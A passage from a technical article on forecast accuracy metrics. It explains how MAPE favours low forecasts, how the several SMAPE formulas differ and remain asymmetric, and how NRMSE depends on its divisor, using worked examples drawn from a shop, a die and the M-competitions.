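The argument that led to the median for absolute error applies again, except that each outcome is weighted by p/y instead of p. The best forecast is therefore a weighted median, the point at which the running total of the weights reaches half their sum. An outcome of 1 counts ten times as much as an equally likely outcome of 10.

For the shop's six weeks, treated as equally likely outcomes, the weights are:

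| Sales | Weight (1/sales) | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 8.4% | 75.5% |
| 9 | 0.111 | 7.5% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 6.7% | 89.6% |
| 12 | 0.083 | 5.6% | 95.2% |
| 14 | 0.071 | 4.8% | 100.0% |

The slow week has more than half of the weight, so the best constant forecast is 1. If the shop had sold 2 cases that week, the best forecast would be 2. If it had sold just one more, 3, the slow week would have only 40% of the weight and the best forecast would rise from 2 to 8.

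Gneiting calls this weighted median the (−1)-median because the probability of each outcome y is multiplied by y to the power of −1. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual value changes the power to +1, which gives large outcomes more weight.

He also proves more generally that if a score is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the actual value, the optimal forecast is the same feature as before, but of the reweighted distribution. Squaring the percentage errors therefore doesn't remove the bias. The optimal forecast becomes the mean with each outcome weighted by 1/y², which is 1.42 cases for the shop.

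More than one forecast can minimise the expected MAPE. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, give the example of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Every forecast from 1 to 2 has an expected error of 40%, so a forecast of 1 scores as well as a forecast of 2, the true mean and median.

They also prove that if values close to zero are too likely, the expected percentage error is infinite for every forecast except zero, even when an exact zero never occurs. For any other forecast, the expected error is finite exactly when the average of 1/|y| is finite. The volatile asset in Gneiting's simulation fails this condition, which is why his Mr. Bayes forecast values close to zero when he knew he would be scored by percentage error.

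### Rolling a die

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, warn against using MAPE to choose a forecasting method or to reward forecasters for accuracy. Their demonstration, described on the SAS blog, treats each roll of a fair die as the demand for a product. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 2 minimises MAPE. This is because MAPE divides each error by the actual roll, which gives the rolls 1 to 6 weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. The weights add up to 2.45, and the best forecast is the roll at which their running total passes half of that.

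| Forecast | Bias | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 59.2% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.83 | **51.7%** |
| 3 | 0.5 | **1.50** | 60.8% |
| 3.5 | 0 | **1.50** | 71.0% |
| 4 | −0.5 | **1.50** | 81.1% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1.83 | 109.7% |
| 6 | −2.5 | 2.50 | 145.0% |

Forecasts of 3 and 4 are equally far from the mean and have the same MAE, but the MAPE for 4 is 20 percentage points higher. Even a forecast of 1, the lowest possible roll, has a lower MAPE than the mean. A company that ordered 2 units per roll would have 200 units to meet a demand of about 350 over 100 rolls. SAS concludes that forecasters whose only job is to minimise MAPE will deliberately forecast too low, and this could lead to chronic shortages.

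Kolassa and Martin also tried four other percentage errors, including SMAPE, and each can encourage a biased forecast. The die's mean is 3.5, but the best forecast is 5 when the error is divided by the forecast, 4 when it is divided by the larger of the forecast and the actual value, and 3 when each error is capped at 100%. The direction of the bias depends on the divisor and the cap.

The same thing happens with professional forecasts. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (*Operations Research*) compares ways of combining analysts' stock price forecasts into one. Methods that always gave a lower figure than the mean or median of the forecasts generally scored better on percentage errors. Methods that gave a higher figure scored better on relative errors, which divide by the forecast. A firm choosing between such methods could easily mistake the metric's bias for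 a method's skill.

### Skewed distributions

Die rolls have a symmetric distribution, so the bias doesn't require skewness. Kolassa names two separate causes, a skewed distribution and a wide spread relative to the mean, and sales and prices often have both.

The lognormal distribution is a common model for such data. The logarithm of the outcome, x = ln y, follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The outcome itself has a median of exp(μ) and a mean of exp(μ + σ²/2). Dividing by y is the same as multiplying by e⁻ˣ, so the reweighted density of x is proportional to

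exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) × e⁻ˣ.

If the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the forecast that minimises expected MAPE is the median of the outcome's distribution after weighting each value by its reciprocal. Under this weighting, the logarithm is still normally distributed with variance σ², but its mean falls to μ − σ². The optimal forecast is therefore exp(μ − σ²), which is exp(−3σ²/2) times the mean outcome. With σ = 1, the forecast is only 22% of the mean.

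Kolassa's example has μ = 1 and σ = 1:

| Forecast | Value | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE optimum | 1.0 | 68% |
| Median | 2.7 | 113% |
| Mean | 4.5 | 197% |

A forecaster who knew this distribution perfectly and reported its mean or median would have a higher MAPE than someone who always forecast zero.

The optimum in this example is also the mode, the peak of the distribution. Kolassa notes that this match is specific to the lognormal, although Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, describes the MAPE optimum as roughly the mode for skewed distributions in general. The gamma distribution is another common model for skewed data. When its mode is 1 and its mean is 2, the MAPE optimum is 0.69, so even a forecast of the most likely value is too high to minimise MAPE.

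### Fitting a model by MAPE

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the distribution, so she usually fits a model to past data, and many programs let her do this by minimising MAPE. De Myttenaere and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising total absolute error with each observation weighted by 1/|y|, which any median regression software that accepts weights can do. Because small actual values get the largest weights, the fitted model follows them most closely.

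They tested this on a simulated wavy curve with random noise, shifted away from zero by a constant. They fitted two models to 1,000 points, one by MAE and the other by MAPE, then measured the MAPE of both on 1,000 new points.

| Constant added | MAPE when fitted by MAE | MAPE when fitted by MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 187.8% | 100.1% |
| 0.5 | 72.3% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 39.5% |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 11.0% |
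| 10 | 2.39% | 2.40% |
| 100 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

When the data were near zero, the model fitted by MAPE had a much lower MAPE than the one fitted by MAE, but partly because it predicted values very close to zero wherever the actual values could be either positive or negative. Such predictions guarantee an error of about 100% and avoid larger ones. When the data were well away from zero, the two models were practically the same, and the one fitted by MAE sometimes had a slightly lower MAPE.

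*N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) accepts MAPE as the usual measure in its field and tries to correct the bias during training. Its loss function multiplies the percentage error by 2τ when the forecast is too low and by 2(1 − τ) when it is too high. Setting τ to 0.5 gives ordinary MAPE, and a higher value pushes forecasts up. The forecaster chooses τ by checking for bias on data held back from training.

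For the lognormal distribution with σ = 1, τ would have to be 0.93 to raise the optimal forecast to the mean. The metric would then penalise a forecast that is too low 14 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. A correction this large suggests that MAPE was the wrong starting point. For total electricity demand, where errors are a few per cent, τ can stay close to 0.5.

### The log ratio and the median percentage error

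Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, argues that most practitioners don't know that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. He proposes replacing the percentage error with the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value, ln(f/y). Forecasting 150 when the actual value is 100 gives 0.405, and forecasting 100 when the actual value is 150 gives −0.405, so the two errors count equally once squared.

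Tofallis tested the log ratio on simulated data in which the random error multiplies the true value, so the scatter grows with that value. The log ratio was far better than MAPE at choosing the right model. These data suit a measure based on ratios, so the result is weaker evidence for how it performs on data with constant scatter.

Another advantage of the log ratio is that its optimal forecast is easy to describe. The average of (ln f − ln y)² is smallest when ln f equals the mean of ln y, which makes f the geometric mean. But the geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the outcomes vary. It is 7.0 cases for the shop, against a mean of 9, and 2.99 for the die, against 3.5. For a lognormal distribution it equals the median, which is 61% of the mean when σ = 1. The log ratio is much less biased than MAPE, but a company that needs correct totals would still order too little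 if it used the log ratio. The log ratio also requires every forecast and every actual value to be positive.

Armstrong and Collopy suggest the simpler change of taking the median of the percentage errors instead of their mean. This reduces the bias because a few huge errors no longer dominate the score. For the die, a forecast of 3.75 gives the lowest median of the six possible percentage errors, and it is slightly above the mean roll of 3.5. However, improving a single forecast usually has little effect on the median, and Armstrong and Collopy found it of little value for tuning a model.

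### Users who care about relative error

MAPE is appropriate for someone whose loss is proportional to the error divided by the actual value. For that person, the low forecast is the right one and the mean is too high. De Myttenaere and colleagues give two examples of users who think in relative terms: investors, who usually measure gains and losses as percentages, and customers, who sometimes react more to the relative change in a price than to the amount.

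Both examples support using relative errors, but they don't show that errors should be relative to the actual value, as they are in MAPE. An investor who pays 100 for a share that turns out to be worth 80 has lost 20% of her money. If 100 was her forecast of its value, MAPE counts the error as 25%, because it divides by 80. The 20% figure comes from dividing by the forecast, and a measure that does this favours forecasts that are too high.

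### When the bias is negligible

The size of the bias depends on how uncertain each forecast is relative to its level. A series can vary widely and still produce little bias if most of its movement is predictable. For lognormal outcomes, a small σ is roughly equal to the relative spread, so σ = 0.1 means that outcomes typically differ from the forecast level by about 10%.

| σ | Best forecast under MAPE, as a share of the mean | Its expected MAPE | Expected MAPE of forecasting the mean |
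|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 22.3% | 68.3% | 197.2% |

A good model with a MAPE of 8% or less therefore has little to gain from forecasting low. The incentive is noticeable at 16%, and at 40% minimising MAPE can lower the forecast by almost a third. The best of Ghanavati and Mosallaei's models of New England electricity demand had a MAPE of 1.87%, which corresponds to a bias of less than 0.1%. For the sales of a single product in a single shop, errors of 40% or more are common, and the bias is too large to ignore.

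Some disagreements between MAPE and other metrics probably have causes other than this bias. For example, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained forecasting model, with classical methods on eight kinds of simulated series. On one kind, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE, 2.36, followed by TimesFM-3 with 2.80 and an automatically selected ARIMA model, a standard statistical method, with 2.86. The ARIMA model had the lowest MASE for every series length from 48 observations upwards.

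The paper attributes the change in ranking to MAPE's asymmetry between high and low forecasts. If the scores are percentages, as their size suggests, the asymmetry is probably too small to explain the change. A forecast of 103 for an actual value of 100 has an error of 3.0%, while a forecast of 100 for an actual value of 103 has an error of 2.9%. This 0.1-point difference is much smaller than the half-point gap between the seasonal naive forecast and the ARIMA model. A more likely explanation is that the two measures weight the individual series differently, since MAPE divides by the level of each series and MASE divides by how much it varied in the past.

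## SMAPE: definitions, bounds and the asymmetry that remains

MAPE favours low forecasts because it divides each error by the actual value alone. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) divides by the average of the actual value and the forecast instead:

SMAPE = (100%/n) Σ |y − f| / ((|y| + |f|)/2)

A forecast that is too high now also increases the divisor, which limits its percentage error. No single error can exceed 200%. Here are the shop's six weeks again, with forecasts that are always 9 cases (A), always 1 case (B) and always 3 cases too high (C).

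| Week | Actual | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.5% | 163.6% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 12 | 28.6% | 169.2% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 11.8% | 155.6% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 14 | 43.5% | 173.3% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 160.0% | 0.0% | 120.0% |
| 6 | 9 | 0.0% | 160.0% | 28.6% |
| **SMAPE** | | **42.4%** | **137.0%** | **41.3%** |
| **MAPE** | | **147.2%** | **75.2%** | **74.5%** |

SMAPE reverses MAPE's ranking of A and B, giving B a score more than three times A's. MAE and RMSE also rank B last. The slow week still accounts for 63% of A's total, down from 91% under MAPE. The best constant forecast rises from 1 case under MAPE to 10 under SMAPE, one case above the mean.

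### Four formulas and their true ranges

Several formulas share the name. Rob Hyndman traces their history on his blog, Hyndsight. Armstrong proposed the first in 1985 and called it the "adjusted MAPE", although he and Collopy did not mention it in their 1992 comparison of error measures. Flores halved it in 1986. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993 for a slightly different formula, without crediting Armstrong, and Chen and Yang put separate absolute values in the divisor in an unpublished working paper of 2004. For a single period, the four formulas are:

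- Armstrong: 200% × |y − f| / (y + f)
- Flores: 100% × |y − f| / (y + f)
- Makridakis: 200% × |y − f| / |y + f|
- Chen and Yang: 2 × |y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

The M3 competition, which Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, compared forecasting methods on 3,003 series. It went back to Armstrong's formula, again without credit. Its successor, M4, used Chen and Yang's version, multiplied by 100%.

If no actual value or forecast is negative, Armstrong's, Makridakis's and Chen and Yang's formulas give the same score, between 0 and 200%, and Flores's gives half of it. These relationships no longer hold with negative values. Suppose the shop sells 10 cases, and a method that extrapolates a falling trend forecasts −8 or −12. The last two columns show the scores as percentages.

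| Version | Range claimed | True range | Forecast −8 | Forecast −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) | 0 to 200% | no limit in either direction | 1,800% | −2,200% |
| Flores (1986) | up to 100% | no limit in either direction | 900% | −1,100% |
| Makridakis (1993) | – | 0 upwards, no maximum | 1,800% | 2,200% |
| Makridakis and Hibon (2000) | −200% to 200% | no limit in either direction | 1,800% | −2,200% |
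| Chen and Yang (2004) | 0 to 200% | 0 to 200% | 200% | 200% |

When the actual value and the forecast have opposite signs, their sum is smaller in magnitude than the error and can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the ratio is unbounded. Armstrong's bounds hold only when the data and forecasts are never negative, and Hyndman presumes that Armstrong never imagined any other case. Makridakis and Hibon allowed for negative scores, but their limits of −200% and 200% fail for the same reason.

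Under Armstrong's formula, the forecast of −12 has a negative score, which is lower than the 0% for a perfect forecast, so a program that picks the lowest average would select it over the perfect one. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports negative SMAPEs on real series, even though SMAPE was supposed to be an absolute error.

This affects how far anyone can trust the M3 results. All the actual values in M3 were positive, but some of the forecasts were negative, so the choice of formula changes the scores. Hyndman tried every definition and could not reproduce the published figures. A 2018 paper by Makridakis and two colleagues, *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, presents the version with separate absolute values as the measure "originally used in the M3 Competition", although the M3 paper printed a different one.

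### Scores on the 0–100% and 0–200% scales

Even when the denominator uses separate absolute values, two scales remain in use. *sMAPE*, a page in Oracle's business software documentation, divides the error by |y| + |f|, which gives a maximum of 100%. *Error Analysis*, the equivalent page from Infor, divides by half that sum, which gives a maximum of 2, or 200%. The shop's Forecast A would score 21.2% with Oracle's formula and 42.4% with Infor's. A company that switched formulas would see its reported error double or halve with no change in its forecasts.

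The choice of formula doesn't change the ranking of methods, as long as every score uses the same one. Comparing a published score with one's own can mislead if the formulas differ. A reader who knows both formulas can double the lower-scale figure, but papers and software often omit the formula or describe it wrongly. TorchMetrics gives a range of 0 to 1 for a formula that reaches 2. The *SMAPE* page in the documentation for permetrics, a Python library, lists four variants with maximums of 200%, 2, 1 and 100%, but it credits the halved version to Makridakis, while Hyndman's history credits Flores.

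Neither scale is a percentage in the ordinary sense. For positive values, the score depends only on the ratio r between the larger and the smaller of the two numbers:

SMAPE for one period = 200% × (r − 1)/(r + 1)

On the 0–200% scale, a score of 100% means that the forecast was three times the actual value or one third of it. Small scores on this scale are close to the percentage error, so Infor's guidance that 0.05 means a deviation of about 5% is correct. On the 0–100% scale, a 5% deviation scores about 2.5%.

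### What is still asymmetric

Swapping the actual value and the forecast changes MAPE but not SMAPE. When the actual value stays fixed, forecasts equally far above and below it have the same MAPE but different SMAPE scores.

| Forecast when the actual value is 100 | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200% |
| 10 | 90% | 163.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 10% | 9.5% |
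| 150 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 200 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 900% | 163.6% |
| 10,000 | 9,900% | 196.0% |

The forecasts of 50 and 150 both miss the actual value of 100 by 50, but the low one scores 66.7% and the high one 40%. The formula with r gives the low forecast a higher score because 100 is twice 50, while 150 is only one and a half times 100. Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, called the measure "far from symmetric", particularly when the errors are large. The gap between the low and high forecasts' scores is one percentage point when both miss by 10 units, and nearly 27 points when both miss by 50.

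Goodwin and Lawton also showed that a larger absolute error can produce a lower, and therefore better, score. With an actual value of 100, a forecast of 150 misses by 50 and scores 40%, while a forecast of 60 misses by 40 and scores 50%. The results can be stranger when forecasts are negative. If the actual value is 10, Makridakis's 1993 formula gives 2,200% for a forecast of −12 but 400% for a forecast of −30, which is much further away. The version with separate absolute values gives 200% for every negative forecast of a positive value, including both of these.

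Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, tested the asymmetry on a simulated series of ten values, with one forecast 10% too high and another 10% too low. Of the nine measures they compared, only SMAPE scored the two forecasts differently, and it penalized the low one more. They also offer the most charitable reading of Armstrong's aim, which is that the worst possible low and high forecasts should count equally. For positive data, those forecasts are zero and infinity, and SMAPE scores both at 200%.

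After thirty years of argument, some reference works still misdescribe SMAPE's asymmetry. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) states that overestimates and underestimates of the same size receive identical scores, and recommends SMAPE for inventory management on that basis. Infor also describes equal treatment, but its example swaps 50 and 100 between actual value and forecast, which shows only that exchanging the two leaves SMAPE unchanged. permetrics warns of an asymmetry but reverses it, saying that SMAPE penalizes forecasts more heavily when they are too high, so a planner who trusted the warning would correct for the bias in the wrong direction.

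### Which forecast SMAPE rewards

SMAPE can favour high forecasts, whereas MAPE favours low ones. *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* describes SMAPE as significantly biased toward large forecasts. This is true for a fair die, although "significantly" somewhat overstates the bias. The mean roll is 3.5, and expected SMAPE is lowest for a forecast of 4, at 46.2%, compared with 47.5% for a forecast of 3, while expected MAPE is lowest for a forecast of 2.

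The result can differ for other distributions. If sales are either 50 or 150 with equal probability, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have an expected SMAPE of 50%, while a forecast of the mean, 100, has a higher expected SMAPE of 53.3%.

Asked which statistic minimises SMAPE, R-bloggers answered in 2019 that "we don't know". No neat name exists for it, but calculus does give a condition. If outcomes are positive and vary smoothly, and p is the probability of each outcome y, the best forecast f must satisfy

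Σ p × y/(y + f)² over outcomes below f = Σ p × y/(y + f)² over outcomes above f.

The forecast f that minimizes expected SMAPE is a weighted median of the outcomes y, like MAPE's optimum but with different weights. SMAPE's weight is greatest when y equals f and falls on either side, so outcomes far from the forecast have little influence. Because the weights also depend on f, a forecaster has to find the optimum numerically. More than one forecast can be a weighted median under its own weights, and the search can stop at one that doesn't minimize expected SMAPE.

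For lognormal outcomes, the forecast that minimises expected SMAPE is the median, because the distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale and SMAPE treats errors in both directions alike on that scale. In Kolassa's earlier example, the median is 2.7 and the mean is 4.5, so a forecaster who minimises SMAPE would underestimate total demand by 39%. This is much better than MAPE's optimum of 1.0, but it shows that SMAPE's best forecast can lie far below the mean even though SMAPE penalises a low forecast more heavily than an equally distant high one.

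### Zero actual values

SMAPE's maximum of 200% only partly solves MAPE's problem with zeros. If a shop sells nothing in a week and the forecast was positive, the error equals the forecast and the divisor is half the forecast, so the score is 200% however large the forecast was.

When the outcome is zero, SMAPE is 200% for any positive forecast. Forecasts of 1 case and 1,000 cases get the same score in a week without sales, so SMAPE can't distinguish between them that week. An outcome of zero also has zero weight in the condition for the best forecast. The best positive forecast is therefore the same as it would be if the weeks without sales were left out.

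That leaves the choice between forecasting zero and forecasting something. When the forecast and the actual value are both zero, the formula gives 0/0, and somebody has to decide what that means. Kazemzadeh and Naderi ask for an explicit convention. permetrics counts the period as a perfect score of 0. Suppose demand for a spare part is 5 on a fraction q of days and 0 on the rest. With 0/0 counted as 0, the expected scores are:

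- Always 0: 200% × q
- Always 5: 200% × (1 − q)

Any forecast between 0 and 5 is worse than 5, because it scores the same on days without demand and has an error on the others. The best forecast is therefore 0 whenever demand occurs on less than half of days. If demand occurs on 3 days in 10, always forecasting 0 scores 60%, always forecasting 5 scores 140%, and always forecasting the true mean of 1.5 scores 172%.

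Leaving out the undefined days instead reverses the decision. The zero forecast is then scored only on the three days with demand and gets 200%, while a forecast of 5 still gets 140%. The recommendation changes from no stock to more than three times the average demand because of a line of code that few users will look at.

The threshold of one half applies when demand always has the same size. When demand varies, a forecast of zero can minimize expected SMAPE even for parts that sell on more than half of days. Suppose a part sells on 56% of days, and the quantity sold on those days is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Always forecasting zero gives an expected SMAPE of 112.0%, while the best positive forecast, 4, gives 113.9%. A forecast of 1 minimizes expected MAE, and mean demand is 1.96.

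### Kolassa's case against the measure

These faults matter most for counts, such as the number of units of a product that a shop sells in a day. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, points out that when the actual values are counts, the forecast with the lowest expected SMAPE is always a whole number, and is zero when enough of the values are zero. As a forecast rises from one count to the next, the outcomes below it lose weight faster than those above it. The expected score can therefore change from rising to falling between the two counts, but not from falling to rising, so it has no minimum between them.

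Whole-number forecasts can be a problem even for products that sell in whole units, because the mean of a count is rarely a whole number and a planner needs the mean to order the right amount over a month. Suppose customers arrive independently at a steady rate, so that daily sales follow a Poisson distribution. The forecast with the lowest expected SMAPE is 0 when sales average 0.7 a day and 1 when they average 0.8. Ordering the forecast amount for 100 days would mean buying nothing to meet an expected demand of 70 units, and 100 units to meet an expected demand of 80.

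Kolassa concludes that SMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. When actual values are large and errors are small, SMAPE and MAPE are nearly equal. A forecast 2% too high scores 1.98% instead of 2%, so SMAPE adds little except ambiguity about which formula was used. When actual values are often zero, SMAPE rewards useless forecasts.

Positive data with large errors, like the shop's, falls between those two cases, and there SMAPE does better than MAPE because it ranks the absurd Forecast B last. But for a single shop, MAE also ranks B last, and the forecast that minimizes MAE is the median, which is easy to explain. This middle case is therefore a weak reason to keep SMAPE.

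### Modified versions

One common attempt to fix SMAPE's divisor replaces |y| + |f| with the larger of |y| + |f| + ε and 0.5 + ε, with ε usually set to 0.1. The divisor then never falls below 0.6, and a period in which both values are zero scores 0. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses a variant with a constant of 0.1 because both of its datasets contain values close to zero, which made ordinary SMAPE unstable. For example, ordinary SMAPE is 164% when the actual value is 0.001 and the forecast is 0.01, although the error is trivial.

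As with MAPE, a constant in the divisor makes the score depend on the units. In a week with no sales, a forecast of 0.1 cases scores 33% under this version. The same forecast in bottles is 1.2 and scores 185%. When a series has values in the thousands, the constant has almost no effect, so any sizeable forecast for a week with no sales still scores close to 200%.

*Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) proposes another modification of SMAPE, intended to work for both large-valued and intermittent series as long as no actual value or forecast is negative. Slawek Smyl won the M4 competition, where SMAPE was part of the score. He abbreviates his measure msMAPE, but Chen and Yang had already used that name for a version with an extra term in the divisor.

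The journal Foresight printed his proposal next to Hyndman's history of the percentage error and a reply from Kolassa. In *Know Your Errors!*, Kolassa (2025) called for simulating what any error metric does in a variety of situations, which is a fair demand to make of every new measure in this family. A few minutes of simulation would reveal the zero forecast for a part that sells on 56% of days, which the formula's range and symmetry don't show.

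### Why the M-competitions used it

According to *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, the organisers of the M3 forecasting competition replaced MAPE with SMAPE to try to overcome MAPE's problems near zero and its bias towards low forecasts. Their fuller argument is in an INSEAD working paper, *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, which judges the major measures by two statistical and two user-oriented criteria. It finds that every measure involves trade-offs and none is superior to all the others. For reporting how well a particular method did, it prefers SMAPE and the mean squared error.

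There is evidence that SMAPE resists outliers, which matters in a competition across thousands of series, where a handful could otherwise dominate the score. Chen and colleagues corrupted one value out of ten in a simulated forecast. In the most extreme version, RMSE rose about 36-fold and MAE about 15-fold, while SMAPE was much less sensitive. They found the same on the M3 data, using the first six periods of each forecast. When they trimmed the extreme errors at a 3% level, the MAPE of Theta, a simple statistical method that did best in M3, fell from 14.85% to 10.49%, while its SMAPE fell only from 11.49% to 10.18%.

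The same reasoning appeals to people who score things other than time series. *CAPTURe* (2025), a test of how well AI models count partly hidden objects in images, uses the 0–100% version so that questions with many objects don't outweigh questions with few, and so that a few wild answers can't ruin an otherwise good result. Whether limiting the effect of wild answers is desirable depends on how much harm large errors do. For an actual value of 100, a forecast of 10,000 gets an error score only a fifth higher than a forecast of 1,000, which may be acceptable for ranking methods but not for managing a warehouse.

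The organisers later accepted the criticism about symmetry. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* states that SMAPE penalises large positive errors, meaning forecasts that are too low, more than negative ones, and adds the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to complement it. M4 also used both measures for its 100,000 series in 2018. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the official ranking used an overall weighted average that combined them, and the results also listed each separately.

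The headline results of forecasting competitions nevertheless used SMAPE. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, report that Smyl's winning method improved on the SMAPE of the benchmark, a combination of simple methods, by 9.4%. For M3, they put Theta's advantage over the Box–Jenkins method, a standard statistical approach, at 1%. They use the contrast to argue that a long "forecasting winter" had ended, but the two figures are in different units. The 9.4% is a relative improvement, while the 1% is the percentage-point difference between the published M3 averages of 13.01% for Theta and 14.01% for Box–Jenkins. In relative terms, Theta's improvement was about 7%. The benchmarks differ too, so the gap between 7% and 9.4% is weak evidence of progress.

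Hyndman sees little point in using SMAPE now except to compare a new method with the published M3 scores. Even that reason is weak, because the forecasts submitted to M3 are freely available in a software package, so anyone can score them again with a different measure.

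## NRMSE: what the error is divided by

MAPE and SMAPE divide every error by a separate number, so one week with low sales can dominate the average. The normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) averages first and divides once:

NRMSE = RMSE / D

NRMSE divides the RMSE by D, a single number in the units of the data, so the units cancel. Authors disagree about which number to use. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists versions that divide by the mean of the actual values, their standard deviation or their range (the highest minus the lowest). Another option is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. Wind and solar forecasters often use a plant's installed capacity, the most it can produce.

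The table applies all five to the shop's six weeks, with forecasts that are always 9 cases (A), always 1 case (B) and always 3 cases too high (C). The capacity row assumes the shop can stock 20 cases.

| Divisor | Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Mean | 9 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 4.08 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| Interquartile range | 3.25 | 1.26 | 2.76 | 0.92 |
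| Capacity | 20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

C ranks first and B last in every row, but C's score varies from 0.15 to 0.92, so an NRMSE of 0.3 can't be interpreted without knowing the divisor. The metric's name gives little indication of which divisor was used. *A Comparative Study of Reservoir Computing for Temporal Signal Processing* (2014) uses "NRMSE" for the range version and "RNMSE" for the standard deviation version, and notes that differing error measures make studies hard to compare.

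Some authors nevertheless grade the score on a fixed scale. *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (2025) divides the RMSE by the mean of the test data and calls a result below 0.10 excellent, 0.10 to 0.20 good, 0.20 to 0.30 fair and anything higher poor. On that scale, Forecast C is poor if its RMSE is divided by the mean, fair if divided by the range and good if divided by capacity. The grades also don't account for how hard the series is to predict. If a series has a standard deviation of 5% of its mean, always forecasting the mean scores 0.05, which the scale rates as excellent.

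*A Comprehensive Survey of Regression Based Loss Functions for Time Series Forecasting* (2022) applies the same four grades to a relative RMSE with yet another divisor. Its formula divides the mean squared error by the sum of the squared forecasts and takes the square root. Because the squared forecasts are summed rather than averaged, the score shrinks as the test gets longer. Forecast A scores 0.19 over six weeks, which is graded good, but would score 0.05 over 100 similar weeks, which is graded excellent.

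### Dividing by the range

The range depends on two observations, so one extreme value can change it greatly. Suppose the shop's sales stay between 1 and 14 cases for 100 weeks, with the same mean and standard deviation as before, and a forecast has an RMSE of 3. Its NRMSE by range is 0.23. In week 101, a wedding party pushes sales to 114 cases when the forecast was 14. The RMSE rises to 10.4, but the range rises from 13 to 113, so the NRMSE falls to 0.09 and the forecast looks more than twice as accurate after missing by 100 cases. With the standard deviation as the divisor, the NRMSE rises from 0.73 to 0.93, and with the mean it rises from 0.33 to 1.03.

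If a forecast entirely misses an enormous outlier, RMSE divided by the range approaches 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. This limit is 0.41 for six weekly observations and 0.10 for 100, so the same outlier can raise the score in a short test and lower it in a long one.

Even without outliers, the range grows with the length of the test, because more observations give more chances of an extreme one. The table shows the average range at each length for normally distributed actual values.

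| Observations | Average range, in standard deviations | NRMSE if the RMSE is half a standard deviation | NRMSE of always forecasting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

When the error is divided by the range, a forecast of the same quality looks twice as good on 1,000 observations as on 10. As the last column shows, a forecaster who ignores all variation gets an error of 15% of the range on 1,000 normal observations, which sounds respectable. Skewed data make the problem worse. For an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average range grows from 2.8 standard deviations at 10 observations to 7.5 at 1,000.

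*Lost in Serialization* (2025), which tests language models on graph problems, reports NRMSE in both its range and standard deviation versions. It explains that a range score of 0.05 can be good for values spread over 0 to 1,000 but poor for values between 0 and 1 that normally fluctuate by about 0.01. In the second case, the forecast is poor because its error is five times the usual fluctuation, and dividing by the range hides this. The width of the interval isn't the reason, since multiplying all the data by 1,000 would leave both scores unchanged.

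One remedy is to divide by the full range of the scale, which doesn't depend on the sample. *RELISH* (2026), a method for predicting numbers with language models, does this for each data set. Its data sets use scales such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, and the translation data, scored out of 100, would otherwise dominate the average. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) rejects the theoretical range of 0 to 100% for questions whose answers are percentages, because the correct answers cover only part of it. If they run from 10% to 30%, an RMSE of 5 percentage points gives an NRMSE of 0.05 with the theoretical range and 0.25 with the observed one. The observed range reflects the difficulty better here, but it depends on the sample again.

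The same paper also uses the name NRMSE for a second measure that divides each error by the size of the data set the question covers. An error of 10 is then 1% of a data set of 1,000 items and 10% of a data set of 100.

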